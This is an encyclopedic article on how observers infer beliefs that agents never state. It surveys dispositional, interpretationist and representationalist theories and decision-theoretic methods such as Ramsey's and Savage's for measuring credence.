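# Inferring Unstated Beliefs from What Agents Say and Do

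## Holding a belief without stating it

Inferring unstated beliefs means working out what an agent takes to be true when the agent has not said so. The evidence is what the agent does, what else it says and sometimes what it leaves unsaid. An agent is anything that acts, including people, animals and some machines. For example, a driver who sees a tourist look the wrong way before stepping off the kerb might infer that he expects traffic from that side. A jury also infers a belief when it decides whether a courier believed that his suitcase contained drugs. Psychologists infer the beliefs of infants who cannot yet talk, and computer scientists now do the same with language models, the AI systems that produce text.

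An observer's claim that an agent has a certain belief is an *attribution*.

### The basic terms

A *belief* is the state of taking something to be true. Most beliefs are mundane, such as that we have heads or that there is a coffee mug on the desk, two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Philosophers use the word without the suggestion of faith or doubt that "I believe" tends to carry in conversation. A person believes a *proposition*, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition, so the belief doesn't depend on any particular wording. Philosophers disagree about what it is to believe something, and therefore about what makes it correct to attribute a belief to someone.

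A *credence* is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If a woman thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her credence that it is open is 0.75. A common definition equates this number with the most, in dollars, that she would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. For her, the ticket's expected value is 0.75 × $1 + 0.25 × $0, or 75 cents. A high credence may still fall short of belief. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the question as open, while she believes outright, with less confidence, that her son is at school.

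An *assertion* is an act, usually of speech, that presents something as true. A neighbour who says that the bins go out on Tuesday has made one. Assertions normally express beliefs. When Galileo asserted that the earth moves, he expressed the belief that it moves, provided that he was sincere and understood his own words (*Propositional Attitudes*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

A belief is *occurrent* while the agent is thinking about it and *standing* when the agent is not. For example, Harry finds plaid ties hideous. His belief is occurrent when a colleague wears one and the thought comes to him. It is standing for the rest of the month, even while he sleeps. Standing beliefs can also be brief. A motorist may believe for two seconds that there is water on the road ahead, then see that it is a mirage.

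A *tacit* belief is one that an observer attributes to an agent who may never have formulated it. It seems natural to say that someone who has learned that the solar system has eight planets also believes it has fewer than four hundred, though she has probably never had that thought. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of people who have never considered whether Ronald McDonald, the hamburger chain's clown, is president of the United States but would agree at once that he is not. How far such attributions may go is a separate question.

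An *unstated* belief is one that the agent has not expressed in words. It can be occurrent, as when a walker looks at the clouds and silently concludes that it will rain, but it is far more often standing or tacit.

### Belief as readiness to act

Harry keeps his belief about ties while he sleeps, so the belief cannot just be a passing thought. In the nineteenth century, the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain and the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce explained belief in terms of readiness to act. Bain held that belief operates when a thing is out of reach but attainable with some effort. A man indoors may believe that he could see the sun by going outside, but a man already looking at the sun has no use for a belief about it. Peirce wrote that a belief puts a person into a condition to behave in a certain way when the occasion comes, rather than making them act at once.

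A condition of this kind is a *disposition*. In his Gifford Lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*, the philosopher H. H. Price explained the notion using a rubber band. The band is elastic even while it lies in a drawer, because it would spring back if someone stretched it and let go. Anyone who calls it elastic accepts a series of such if-statements, most of which nobody will ever test. If beliefs are dispositions, Price argued, then "she believes that p" (where p is any proposition) is an inductive hypothesis about one individual over a limited period. An observer supports it by collecting instances, just as they would support "John nearly always goes to church on Sundays". On this view, the believer has no better access to the belief than the observer does, because nobody can directly inspect a disposition, even their own.

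In the early 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed that to believe a proposition is to entertain it, or have it in mind, while being disposed to act as if it were true. Requiring that the person entertain the proposition rules out cases where people only act as if it were true. For centuries people ate vitamin-rich food and so acted as if vitamins were good for them, but as Price pointed out, they could not have believed this before anyone had the concept of a vitamin. Price also discussed a weaker version that requires only that the person has entertained the proposition at some time, but even that would exclude many tacit beliefs.

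The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had a broader idea of what a believer is ready to do. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he describes a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells himself and others that it is thin, agrees when someone else says so, objects when anyone denies it and draws conclusions from it. He is also prone to skate warily, shudder, picture possible disasters and warn other skaters. Ryle claimed that the belief is a propensity to do and feel all of these things, and that they "hang together on a common propositional hook", meaning that a description of any of them would have to mention thin ice.

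Telling others is only one item on that list. If the skater is alone or has reasons to keep quiet, an observer can still notice his caution and his shudders. Ryle also compared beliefs with aversions and phobias, which people can have without acknowledging them. He classed "believe" as a tendency verb and held that a tendency makes a particular reaction likely but not certain, so one bold glide across the middle of the pond does not prove that the skater thinks the ice is thick.

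A man who says "it is going to rain" expresses his belief, but he need not be relying on it for anything. When he takes his umbrella because it is going to rain, he is relying on that belief. Price noted that some remarks rely on a belief in this way rather than state it. Someone who says "You will need an umbrella when you go out" does not state that it will rain, but has reasoned from that proposition, and a listener can infer it.

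### Why no single act follows from a belief

The readiness theory has a gap because a belief alone does not determine what a person does. In the standard example, a person who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella will keep the water off. Someone who enjoys getting wet can be just as sure of the rain and leave the umbrella at home.

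*Ryle's Behaviorism* (Place, 1999) quotes an objection that Peter Geach made to Ryle in 1957. Ryle had described a gardener who expects rain and therefore leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Geach replied that this counts as rain-expecting behaviour only if the gardener wants the garden to do well. A disgruntled servant who hoped to see it ruined would expect the same rain but behave differently. Geach's other example was Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the marketplace at Uttoxeter and may have begun by standing there bareheaded, waiting for a threatened shower. If so, he expected rain just as the gardener did, but no onlooker could have seen this without knowing that he wished to do penance.

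In *Perceiving*, published the same year, Roderick Chisholm made the same kind of objection to behaviourism, the attempt to define belief purely in terms of behaviour and bodily states. He tested it on expectation, which he thought was among the easiest attitudes to define this way. In his example, Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railroad station within twenty-five minutes. A behaviourist might say that Jones is in a bodily state that meeting her would fulfil, or that failing to meet her would disrupt. But Jones might meet his aunt and take her for somebody else, meet a stranger and take her for his aunt, or be at the railroad station and think it is the bus terminal. In these cases he may not be satisfied or surprised when the definition requires him to be. To repair the definition, the behaviourist has to add who Jones thinks the woman is and where he thinks he is, which brings back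 the mental terms that the definition was supposed to replace.

A definition of belief based on action can still fail after it takes the agent's wants into account. By 1946 Braithwaite had added these to his definition, calling them "springs of action". He now suggested that a man believes p if, on a relevant occasion, he does something that will tend to satisfy his springs of action if p is true, and will not if p is false. Chisholm's counterexample was people who went over Niagara Falls. They wanted to survive and correctly believed that the water at the bottom is deep, but going over the falls did not tend to keep them alive. Braithwaite's formula therefore implies that they did not believe the water was deep. It leaves out their other beliefs, such as a mistaken confidence that deep water would be enough to save them.

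When someone seems to act against a belief he professes, the lapse can have several explanations. Price imagined a man who says he believes that coal gas and air form an explosive mixture. The man notices a smell in the cellar, goes in, strikes a match and causes an explosion. He may never have really believed what he said. Or he may have wanted the insurance money, in which case the match is evidence that he did believe it. He may have had a heavy cold, or never learned what gas smells like, and so not realised that the general rule applied to this cellar. Or he may have panicked and done the one thing he knew he should not do. Price concluded that before inferring a belief or its absence from an action, an observer has to consider the agent's purposes, whether the agent thought the proposition relevant to the situation, and how well the agent stays calm.

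Observers can also attribute a belief to someone who rejects it, since people sometimes act as if a proposition were true when they think it is false. In the familiar story, King Canute's courtiers said that he ruled the sea, and he ordered the tide to turn back. He did it to prove them wrong, but a king who believed them might have done the same.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define belief by outward behaviour alone, although Chisholm allowed that some simple expectancies of infants and animals might be definable in that way. It is much less of a problem for someone who only wants to use behaviour as evidence. Place observed that wants are in the same position, because nobody can predict what a person will do from her aims alone, without some idea of what she thinks will achieve them. He compared beliefs and wants to voltage and resistance in Ohm's law, which together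 determine the current through a wire, though neither does so alone. A belief can affect behaviour without determining it alone, just as voltage affects current.

### The triad of belief, desire and action

People ordinarily explain behaviour by pairing a belief with a desire. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one in it. This explanation relies on the rule that, all else being equal, someone who wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about will take that action.

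Knowing two of an agent's belief, desire and action helps an observer work out the third. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, so his friends predict that he will stay away. The example can be adapted to infer a belief or a desire instead. If his friends know that he is avoiding Sally and see him slip out of a party he was enjoying, they can infer that he thinks she has arrived or is about to. If he knows she is coming and turns up early in his best shirt, they should reconsider whether he wants to avoid her.

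These inferences are looser than a calculation with Ohm's law. Desires compete, so a thirsty man who knows there is a drink in the fridge may stay on the couch because he would rather not get up. Price, drawing on the philosopher Frank Ramsey, described a person's beliefs as a stock of premises for practical reasoning, and a decision usually depends on several of them at once. Someone who believes that this afternoon's bus will be crowded may get to the station early, cycle or ask a motorist for a lift. Each of those acts has other possible explanations (she may simply like cycling). An observer who sees her queue early one week, cycle the next and ask for a lift the week after, always on days when the bus is likely to be full, has much better grounds for attributing the belief to her than an observer who sees only one of those trips.

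### Why sayings are an incomplete record

Asking people what they believe is simpler than inferring it, and often works, but many beliefs go unstated for three reasons. First, most beliefs never come up. An American who never travels may believe that Nice has at least one church and never have occasion to mention it. Second, people withhold or misreport some beliefs. A Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges were wrong in 1937 had every reason to hide it. Third, agents cannot report some of their beliefs, either because they have no language or because other people recognise the attitude before they do, as sometimes happens when the truth would be embarrassing.

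Actions do not reveal every belief either. Price believed, on the authority of geologists, that a land bridge had once joined Britain to the Continent. He was quite sure he believed this, although he had never done anything that depended on it. An observer who ignored what he said would have had almost no evidence of the belief.

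## Choosing a standard for a correct attribution

An observer may attribute a belief to Price, who never acted on it, or to the Muscovite, who hid it. Whether the attribution is correct depends on what it takes to believe something.

Philosophers give three main answers to the question of what makes a belief attribution correct. According to *interpretationism*, an agent has whatever beliefs appear in the account that best explains its behaviour as rational. According to *dispositionalism*, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of that belief. According to *representationalism*, to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role.

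The choice of standard affects what counts as evidence. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described two opposing views of belief. Having a belief might be like having a virus, which is a fact about someone's insides that outsiders can only make good guesses about. If so, a brain scan could in principle overrule everything the person says and does. Or having a belief might be like having talent or style, where the answer depends partly on what the questioner cares about. Dennett thought neither view was right as it stood.

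### Davidson's radical interpretation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an observer could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. He called this *radical interpretation*. As Gross explains in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, the evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. The goal is a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. In Davidson's example, a man called Kurt says "Es regnet". The observer might proceed as follows:

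1. She records which sentences Kurt holds true and when. She can do this before she knows what any of them mean, by noticing what he says or agrees to. She finds that he accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining around him and rejects it when it is dry.
2. She now has two unknowns. Kurt accepts the sentence because of what it means and because of what he believes about the weather. He could mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is sunny and be wrong every time.
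3. She assumes that Kurt is mostly right about his surroundings. This assumption is the *principle of charity*. It gives her his belief, that it is raining, and she can then infer the meaning: "Es regnet" is true when Kurt says it if and only if it is raining near him.
4. She looks for a limited set of rules about words and grammar that gives truth conditions for all of his sentences, including ones she has never heard.
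5. She goes back and revises. If treating Kurt as right about everything would make the rules hopelessly complicated, she attributes some mistakes to him instead.

The principle of charity therefore settles a speaker's beliefs and the meaning of their words together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, roughly the assumption that the speaker's beliefs are consistent, and correspondence, the assumption that they mostly match the world. Davidson wanted a theory of the speaker that "finds him consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

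Davidson also used radical interpretation to say what a believer is. He held that an agent has beliefs if someone could in principle interpret it this way, which is one reason he denied beliefs to creatures without language.

### Lewis's version

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagined an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him and what has happened to him. She knows nothing about his beliefs, his desires or the meaning of his words. Lewis used this case to ask how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, not to propose a practical method.

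Lewis listed six principles that a correct account of Karl must more or less satisfy. Four of them mainly concern his language. For example, he should normally be ready to say what he believes, unless he has a special reason to deceive or be secretive. The other two are charity and the Rationalization Principle, which requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.

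Lewis stated the Rationalization Principle in terms of *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. Karl's action should have the highest expected utility of all the actions open to him, or tie for the highest. Suppose that Karl takes an umbrella, and that he loses 2 units of value by carrying it and would lose 10 by getting wet. If he left it at home, his expected loss would be 10 times his credence in rain. Taking it makes sense only if that credence is at least 0.2, so attributing these desires and a credence of 0.1 to him would violate the principle.

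Lewis thought that Davidson's method put too much weight on language. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all of Karl's behaviour and the evidence Karl has had over his life, treating speech as more behaviour to explain. The observer would work out what Karl's words mean only after that. This order suits unstated beliefs better because the observer doesn't have to start from sentences that Karl accepts. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis conceded that he had posed the problem too individualistically, since Karl is not the only one of his kind.

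### Charity, humanity and a cancelled bus

The crudest form of the principle of charity would have an observer attribute her own beliefs to Karl wherever the other principles allow it. This causes trouble when Karl has had misleading evidence. In "Reference, Meaning and Belief" (1973), Richard Grandy instead proposed a *principle of humanity*, which says that the observer should attribute beliefs and desires that relate to one another and to the world much as her own do.

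Suppose a company has cancelled its 9.35 bus. The observer knows this, but Ana has only last year's timetable. At nine o'clock Ana is at home and has said nothing about buses. An observer who applies crude charity will suppose that Ana also believes there is no 9.35, while one who applies humanity will suppose that Ana believes the bus is running, because anyone relying on that timetable would. When Ana walks to the stop at 9.30, only the second observer will have expected it. The first has to change her mind about what Ana believes or find another reason for the walk.

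Lewis saw the problem too, and his improved version of charity comes close to humanity. It requires that there be some common method of learning from evidence, M, for which the following are approximately true:

- M applied to our evidence gives our beliefs.
- M applied to Karl's evidence gives Karl's beliefs.

He added a similar condition for desires, with a common set of basic values in place of M. The match is only approximate because people's training differs. For example, Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation.

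Under either humanity or improved charity, what an agent has seen and heard is evidence of what it believes. Someone who knows about Ana's timetable can attribute the false belief to her before she acts. The inference also assumes that the agent learns roughly as the observer does, which a human observer can assume more safely about another person than about an octopus.

### Dennett's intentional stance

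Dennett based his version of interpretationism on prediction and distinguished three predictive strategies. A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner takes the *physical stance*, relying on what the pot is made of and how such materials behave. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven takes the *design stance*, relying on what the clock is for. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

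Dennett's main rule is to attribute to a system, as beliefs, all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. Dennett did not usually know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room, though he could easily have counted, because it did not interest him. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool may be right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

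This approach need not count everything as a believer. Dennett considered the lectern in his lecture room, which could be said to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. This attribution correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everyone knew that already, and Dennett had chosen the belief and the desire to fit.

With people, the intentional stance gives predictions that are practically impossible to get any other way. Dennett imagined a prediction contest between a human observer and a Martian who predicts human movements from physics alone. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, ask whether the caller is bringing the boss to dinner and tell him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating an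 enormous number of physical interactions, including how the driver will brake to avoid a collision five miles away. Dennett concluded that Martians who never attributed beliefs would miss a real pattern in human behaviour.

For Dennett, believing p is being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts, where the most predictive interpretation includes p among the system's beliefs. Observers can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

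Dennett also warned against thinking of beliefs as sentences stored in the head. In his example, a diner asks for baked beans and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" The diner wanted beans, but not any particular number of them. Dennett thought conversation often forces people to be more precise about their beliefs in the same way. An observer who infers an unstated belief should therefore not expect one exact wording to be right.

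### Schwitzgebel's dispositional stereotype

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, developed Ryle's idea that a belief is a readiness to do and feel many things. Each belief has a *dispositional stereotype*, which is the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with it. If Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, the stereotype includes:

- outward dispositions, such as going to the fridge when he wants a beer, or telling a guest that there is some
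- felt dispositions, such as being surprised if he opens the fridge and finds none
- cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

Joe has the belief if he matches the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. If he matches the stereotype only partly, he may have an in-between belief.

Some departures from the stereotype don't count against the belief. Joe may keep quiet about his beer when a thirsty guest arrives because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. In either case, an observer can expect him to fit the stereotype again once the guest has left or the bomb is gone. But if Joe denies having any beer, and he isn't lying, under pressure or confused by the question, he will probably depart from the stereotype in other ways too. An observer would then naturally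 conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there. Schwitzgebel doubted that anyone could turn this into an exact rule and thought observers have to rely on practised judgement.

This account avoids Chisholm's objection because Schwitzgebel does not try to define belief without mentioning other mental states. On this account, the Muscovite also has a belief about the purges even if he never shows it, because his private disapproval is part of the stereotype. The drawback for an observer is that whether the attribution is correct depends partly on what only the Muscovite can feel.

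### The case for inner representations

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that beliefs involve sentences in an inner *language of thought*. On his view, a person believes that water is H2O if they have an inner sentence with that meaning and can use it in reasoning and decisions. One of his arguments is that thoughts seem to have parts that people can rearrange. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi.

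In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that dispositions cannot explain how beliefs work. They first argue that a disposition to act needs a mental event to set it off, just as a fragile glass does not break until something hits it. They think the best candidate for this event is the activation of a representation.

They also cite a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. People who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to make a pile of "non-diamonds and non-hearts", although the same cards belong in both piles. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the two groups represented the task differently. On their account, someone looking for non-diamonds and non-hearts recognises a spade as a spade and then has to translate that into the negative description. Saying that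 the second group was disposed to sort slowly, as a dispositionalist could, only restates the result.

Their other evidence includes a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Participants did a boring task, turning knobs, and then agreed to tell other people it was fun. Some received $20 for this and others $1. The $1 group later said they liked the task more than the $20 group did. According to the usual explanation, they felt bad about lying for so little and relieved the discomfort by coming to believe the task was fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think only inner states with causes and effects of their own could follow laws like this.

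Dispositionalists can accept most of these findings. They can agree that representations explain why people have certain dispositions and still deny that the representations are the beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if representations explain the dispositions, a theory of belief should be about representations. The experiments don't settle this disagreement, because it is about which part of the explanation should be called "belief".

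### Do everyday attributions concern inner causes?

People may be able to attribute beliefs correctly without making any claim about what goes on inside the head. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, gives the example of his niece, who freely confesses something to her mother because she believes her mother loves her unconditionally. "Because" could mean that she would not have confessed without the belief, which Curry calls *dependence*. It could also mean that the belief was part of the mental process that produced the confession, which he calls *production*. Curry argues that everyday attributions involve only dependence. Attributing the belief to his niece makes sense of her confession by fitting it into a wider pattern, in which she feels safe with her mother and tells her about everything important.

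Many philosophers and psychologists assume production, often citing Davidson. Fodor found it intuitive and declined to argue for it, writing that "Squabbling about intuitions strikes me as vulgar". Curry reviewed the research on how people attribute beliefs and found no experiments designed to test the assumption. Children's ability to recognise false beliefs correlates with their ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, but this correlation fits dependence just as well.

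Curry finds better support in the psychologist Bertram Malle's work. The more intentional people think an action is, the more likely they are to explain it by the agent's reasons, including beliefs and desires. When behaviour is accidental, they are more likely to cite a mere cause, such as a pain that made a boy cry out. This suggests that people use beliefs to show why an action made sense to the agent, though they may also think that beliefs produce the action.

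Curry's argument is about what people mean when they attribute beliefs, so it leaves open whether the brain contains representations. He accepts that cognitive scientists can use everyday beliefs as models for the inner causes of behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that a scientifically respectable representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". A juror and a cognitive scientist may therefore need different standards for a correct attribution.

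### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that would converse like an intelligent person by looking up its replies. Its programmers first list every possible conversation of up to an hour, typed one sentence at a time, in which one party's replies all make sense. Each time the user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

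Nobody could build this machine. If the user could choose from 1,000 sentences at each of 30 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10^90 conversations, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. He also argued that a similar table could in principle control a robot that behaved like a person in every situation.

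Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, but his machine is also a good test for theories of belief. Suppose it types that its sister lives in Leeds and then sensibly answers questions about visiting her. On Dennett's definition, the machine seems to believe this, because attributing the belief helps predict its replies. A representationalist can deny that the machine has this belief, because it has no stored information about the sister that it uses across different conversations. On Schwitzgebel's account, it matches the stereotype for this belief at most partly, since it has the right verbal dispositions but presumably feels nothing and draws no conclusions.

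Dennett's partial answer was that any real system with such varied behaviour would need an efficient way of representing the world, because the number of possible situations grows far too quickly for a list to cover them. That may be true of every agent anyone will ever meet, but it doesn't show that his definition gives the right result for Block's machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that prompts the opposite reaction. An alien called Rudolfo arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. Both reactions make sense if behaviour is good evidence of belief but facts about an agent's internal workings can sometimes override that evidence. Block thought that Martians who processed information very differently from people could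 still be intelligent. Language models do not look up whole conversations in a table, and whether they have beliefs is a separate question.

### When two attributions fit equally well

Davidson developed radical interpretation from the work of W. V. Quine, who had asked how a linguist could translate an unknown language. In Quine's best-known example, a speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", because the two always appear together. Quine argued that with suitable changes to the translation of other words, both translations could fit everything that speakers would ever say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, it follows that there is no unique correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

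Different combinations of beliefs and desires can also explain the same action. Karl's decision to take his umbrella fits a credence of 0.3 in rain if getting wet would lower his utility by 10 units, and a credence of 0.9 if it would lower it by only 3. More observations usually help to decide between such explanations. *Indeterminacy* is the stronger claim that some explanations would remain tied even given every possible observation.

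Dennett accepted that two rival interpretations of a person might be about equally good, and better than any others. In that case, he thought, there is no further fact about which is right. He expected serious ties to be very rare for humans because human behaviour is so complex. He borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which the longer a coded message is, the less likely two unrelated ways of decoding it are to both make sense.

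Lewis allowed for ties when no account fits perfectly, as may happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he was convinced, though he gave no proof, that two accounts that attribute different beliefs could not both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the principles. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* challenges a more basic assumption, that an interpreter who knew all the physical facts could work out an agent's beliefs from them.

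A representationalist can say that the agent's inner representations determine which of the rival accounts is correct. This doesn't help an observer who knows only what the agent says and does. She can still attribute whatever the rival accounts have in common, such as that Karl thinks rain is possible.

### What each standard implies for an unstated belief

The table below applies the three standards to Joe, assuming he has never mentioned the beer in his fridge. The entry on reaction times relies on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's prediction that, other things being equal, people retrieve a stored belief faster than they infer a new one.

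| Standard | When Joe believes that there is beer in the fridge | Evidence that could overturn the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Lewis, Dennett) | The belief is part of the account that makes best sense of his behaviour and experience. | A rival account predicts his behaviour better, or it turns out that he had no way of learning about the beer. |
| Dispositionalism (Ryle, Schwitzgebel) | He is ready to act, think and feel in enough of the typical ways. | He departs from the pattern without an excuse. For example, he wants a beer and goes out to buy one, or finds the fridge empty and feels no surprise. |
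| Representationalism (Fodor, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | He has a stored representation that there is beer in the fridge, and it is available for reasoning and action. | He answers questions about the beer more slowly than comparable questions about things he has stored, which suggests that he is working out the answer, or some other mechanism turns out to produce his behaviour. |

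## Separating what an agent believes from what it wants

Suppose Joe drives to the shop for beer. He may not know there is some in his fridge, or he may know and want a different kind. An observer cannot tell which from the trip alone. If she can offer Joe options, she can look for a set of choices that only one combination of beliefs and desires would explain. If she can only watch, she can work out how probable each combination is, given what he does. Either way, she has to assume something about Joe that his choices do not show.

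### Ramsey's method

A common way to measure someone's credence is to offer them a bet. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Frank Ramsey considered this method basically sound but inexact. Extra money matters less to people the more they have, and some people enjoy betting while others avoid it. The price someone will pay for a bet therefore depends on more than their credence.

Ramsey also described a case without money. A traveller at a crossroads has taken the road he thinks is right, and he sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is of the road, the shorter the detour he will make to ask. Suppose reaching the right place is worth 10 units of utility to him and reaching the wrong place is worth 0. If he walks on, his expected utility is 10 times his credence that the road is right. If he asks, it is 10 minus the utility he loses by making the detour. If the longest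 detour he would accept loses him 2 units, his credence is 0.8.

That calculation requires the observer to know how much the traveller values each outcome. Ramsey's full method finds the values as well, on the assumption that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Suppose an observer wants to know how confident Mina is that Oslo is further north than Stockholm. She could proceed as follows:

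1. She finds a proposition that Mina does not care about and believes to degree one half. Ramsey called a proposition *ethically neutral* if the agent is indifferent between any two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true. The observer tries "the number of pebbles in this jar is odd". She offers Mina a choice between "a concert if the number is odd, a museum visit if it is even" and the same offer with the prizes swapped. Mina prefers concerts to museums, so if she thought odd more probable than even, she would want the concert on odd. If she is indifferent between the two offers, her credence in odd is 0.5.
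2. She uses the jar to scale Mina's values. She sets the museum at 0 and the concert at 10. If Mina is indifferent between a meal out and "the concert if odd, the museum if even", the meal is worth 5, halfway between them. More comparisons of this kind put other outcomes on the scale. Say that a boat trip comes out at 6.
3. She now offers a choice between the boat trip for certain and "the concert if Oslo is further north than Stockholm, the museum if it is not". If Mina is indifferent, her credence that Oslo is further north is 0.6, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

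In general, suppose an agent is indifferent between an outcome of value *a* for certain and a gamble that gives value *b* if p is true and *c* if it is false. Then *a* = *b* × P(p) + *c* × (1 − P(p)), where P(p) is her credence in p. Rearranging gives:

P(p) = (*a* − *c*) / (*b* − *c*)

The choice of 0 and 10 for the museum and the concert does not affect the answer, because adding the same number to all three values, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the fraction unchanged. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which of two temperature differences is larger.

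The observer has found Mina's credence without asking how sure she is, although the options had to be described in words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, the method assumes that an agent's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. If Mina had a credence of 0.4 in odd and 0.4 in even, she would still be indifferent when the observer swapped the prizes. Philosophers have also questioned the idea of an ethically neutral proposition, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* develops a version of Ramsey's theory that avoids it.

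A more practical worry is that people may not maximise expected utility. If Mina dislikes uncertainty in itself, she might swap the gamble on Oslo for the meal, which is worth only 5, and the formula would put her credence at 0.5 when it is really 0.6. Ramsey had offered the rule as a law of psychology, but in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* he dropped that reading and treated subjective probability as a matter of consistency within the theory.

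### Savage, Anscombe and Aumann

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage extended this approach to choices of every kind. His theory has *states*, which are ways the world might be, and *outcomes*, which are what the agent ends up with. An *act* gives an outcome for every state. Taking an umbrella, for example, keeps Karl dry but gives him something to carry, whether or not it rains.

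Savage compared an agent's credences in two events by considering which event the agent would rather have a prize depend on. If Mina would rather win a holiday if it rains tomorrow than win the same holiday if it snows, she thinks rain is more probable. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, and each outcome has the same utility in every state, then there is exactly one set of credences for which those preferences maximise expected utility. A result of this kind is called a *representation theorem*.

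*Betting against the Zen Monk* (Elliott, 2019) explains how demanding the axioms are. They require the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Karl would have to rank an act that leaves him soaked on a dry day and dry without shelter in a downpour. One axiom also requires infinitely many states, so that the theory can divide the possibilities as finely as it needs to. Elliott quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who calls such proofs of uniqueness "mostly smoke and mirrors".

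Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) simplified the procedure by adding lotteries with known chances, such as a spin of a roulette wheel. The observer lets Mina choose between a prize if Oslo is further north and the same prize if the wheel stops in a marked section, then widens the section until she is indifferent. If that happens when the section covers 60% of the wheel, her credence is 0.6. The observer no longer needs infinitely many states, but Mina has to accept that the wheel is fair.

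### When the value of a prize depends on the facts

These methods assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent whichever way the facts turn out, which is often false. For example, a man might refuse to spend a penny on a ticket that pays £1,000 if he dies this week, even if he thinks his death is quite possible, because he would have no use for the money.

Suppose that Rosa, a farmer, is indifferent between winning £100 if the summer is wet and winning £100 if it is dry. She may think the two equally probable, or she may be fairly sure of a wet summer but value the money more in a dry one. A wet summer would bring a good harvest, so she would hardly notice another £100, while in a drought it would help her to feed her animals. The table shows two accounts of Rosa that fit her indifference equally well.

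| | Credence in a wet summer | Credence in a dry summer | Value of £100 if wet | Value of £100 if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Account B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 62.5 | 250 |

Account B multiplies the value of money by 0.625 in a wet summer and by 2.5 in a dry one. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, the changes in credence and value cancel out for any bet that pays £x if the summer is wet and £y if it is dry. The observer would therefore learn nothing more by offering Rosa other sums. The observer could construct an Account C with any other credences, provided neither was zero, by multiplying the value of money in each kind of summer by the original credence divided by the new one.

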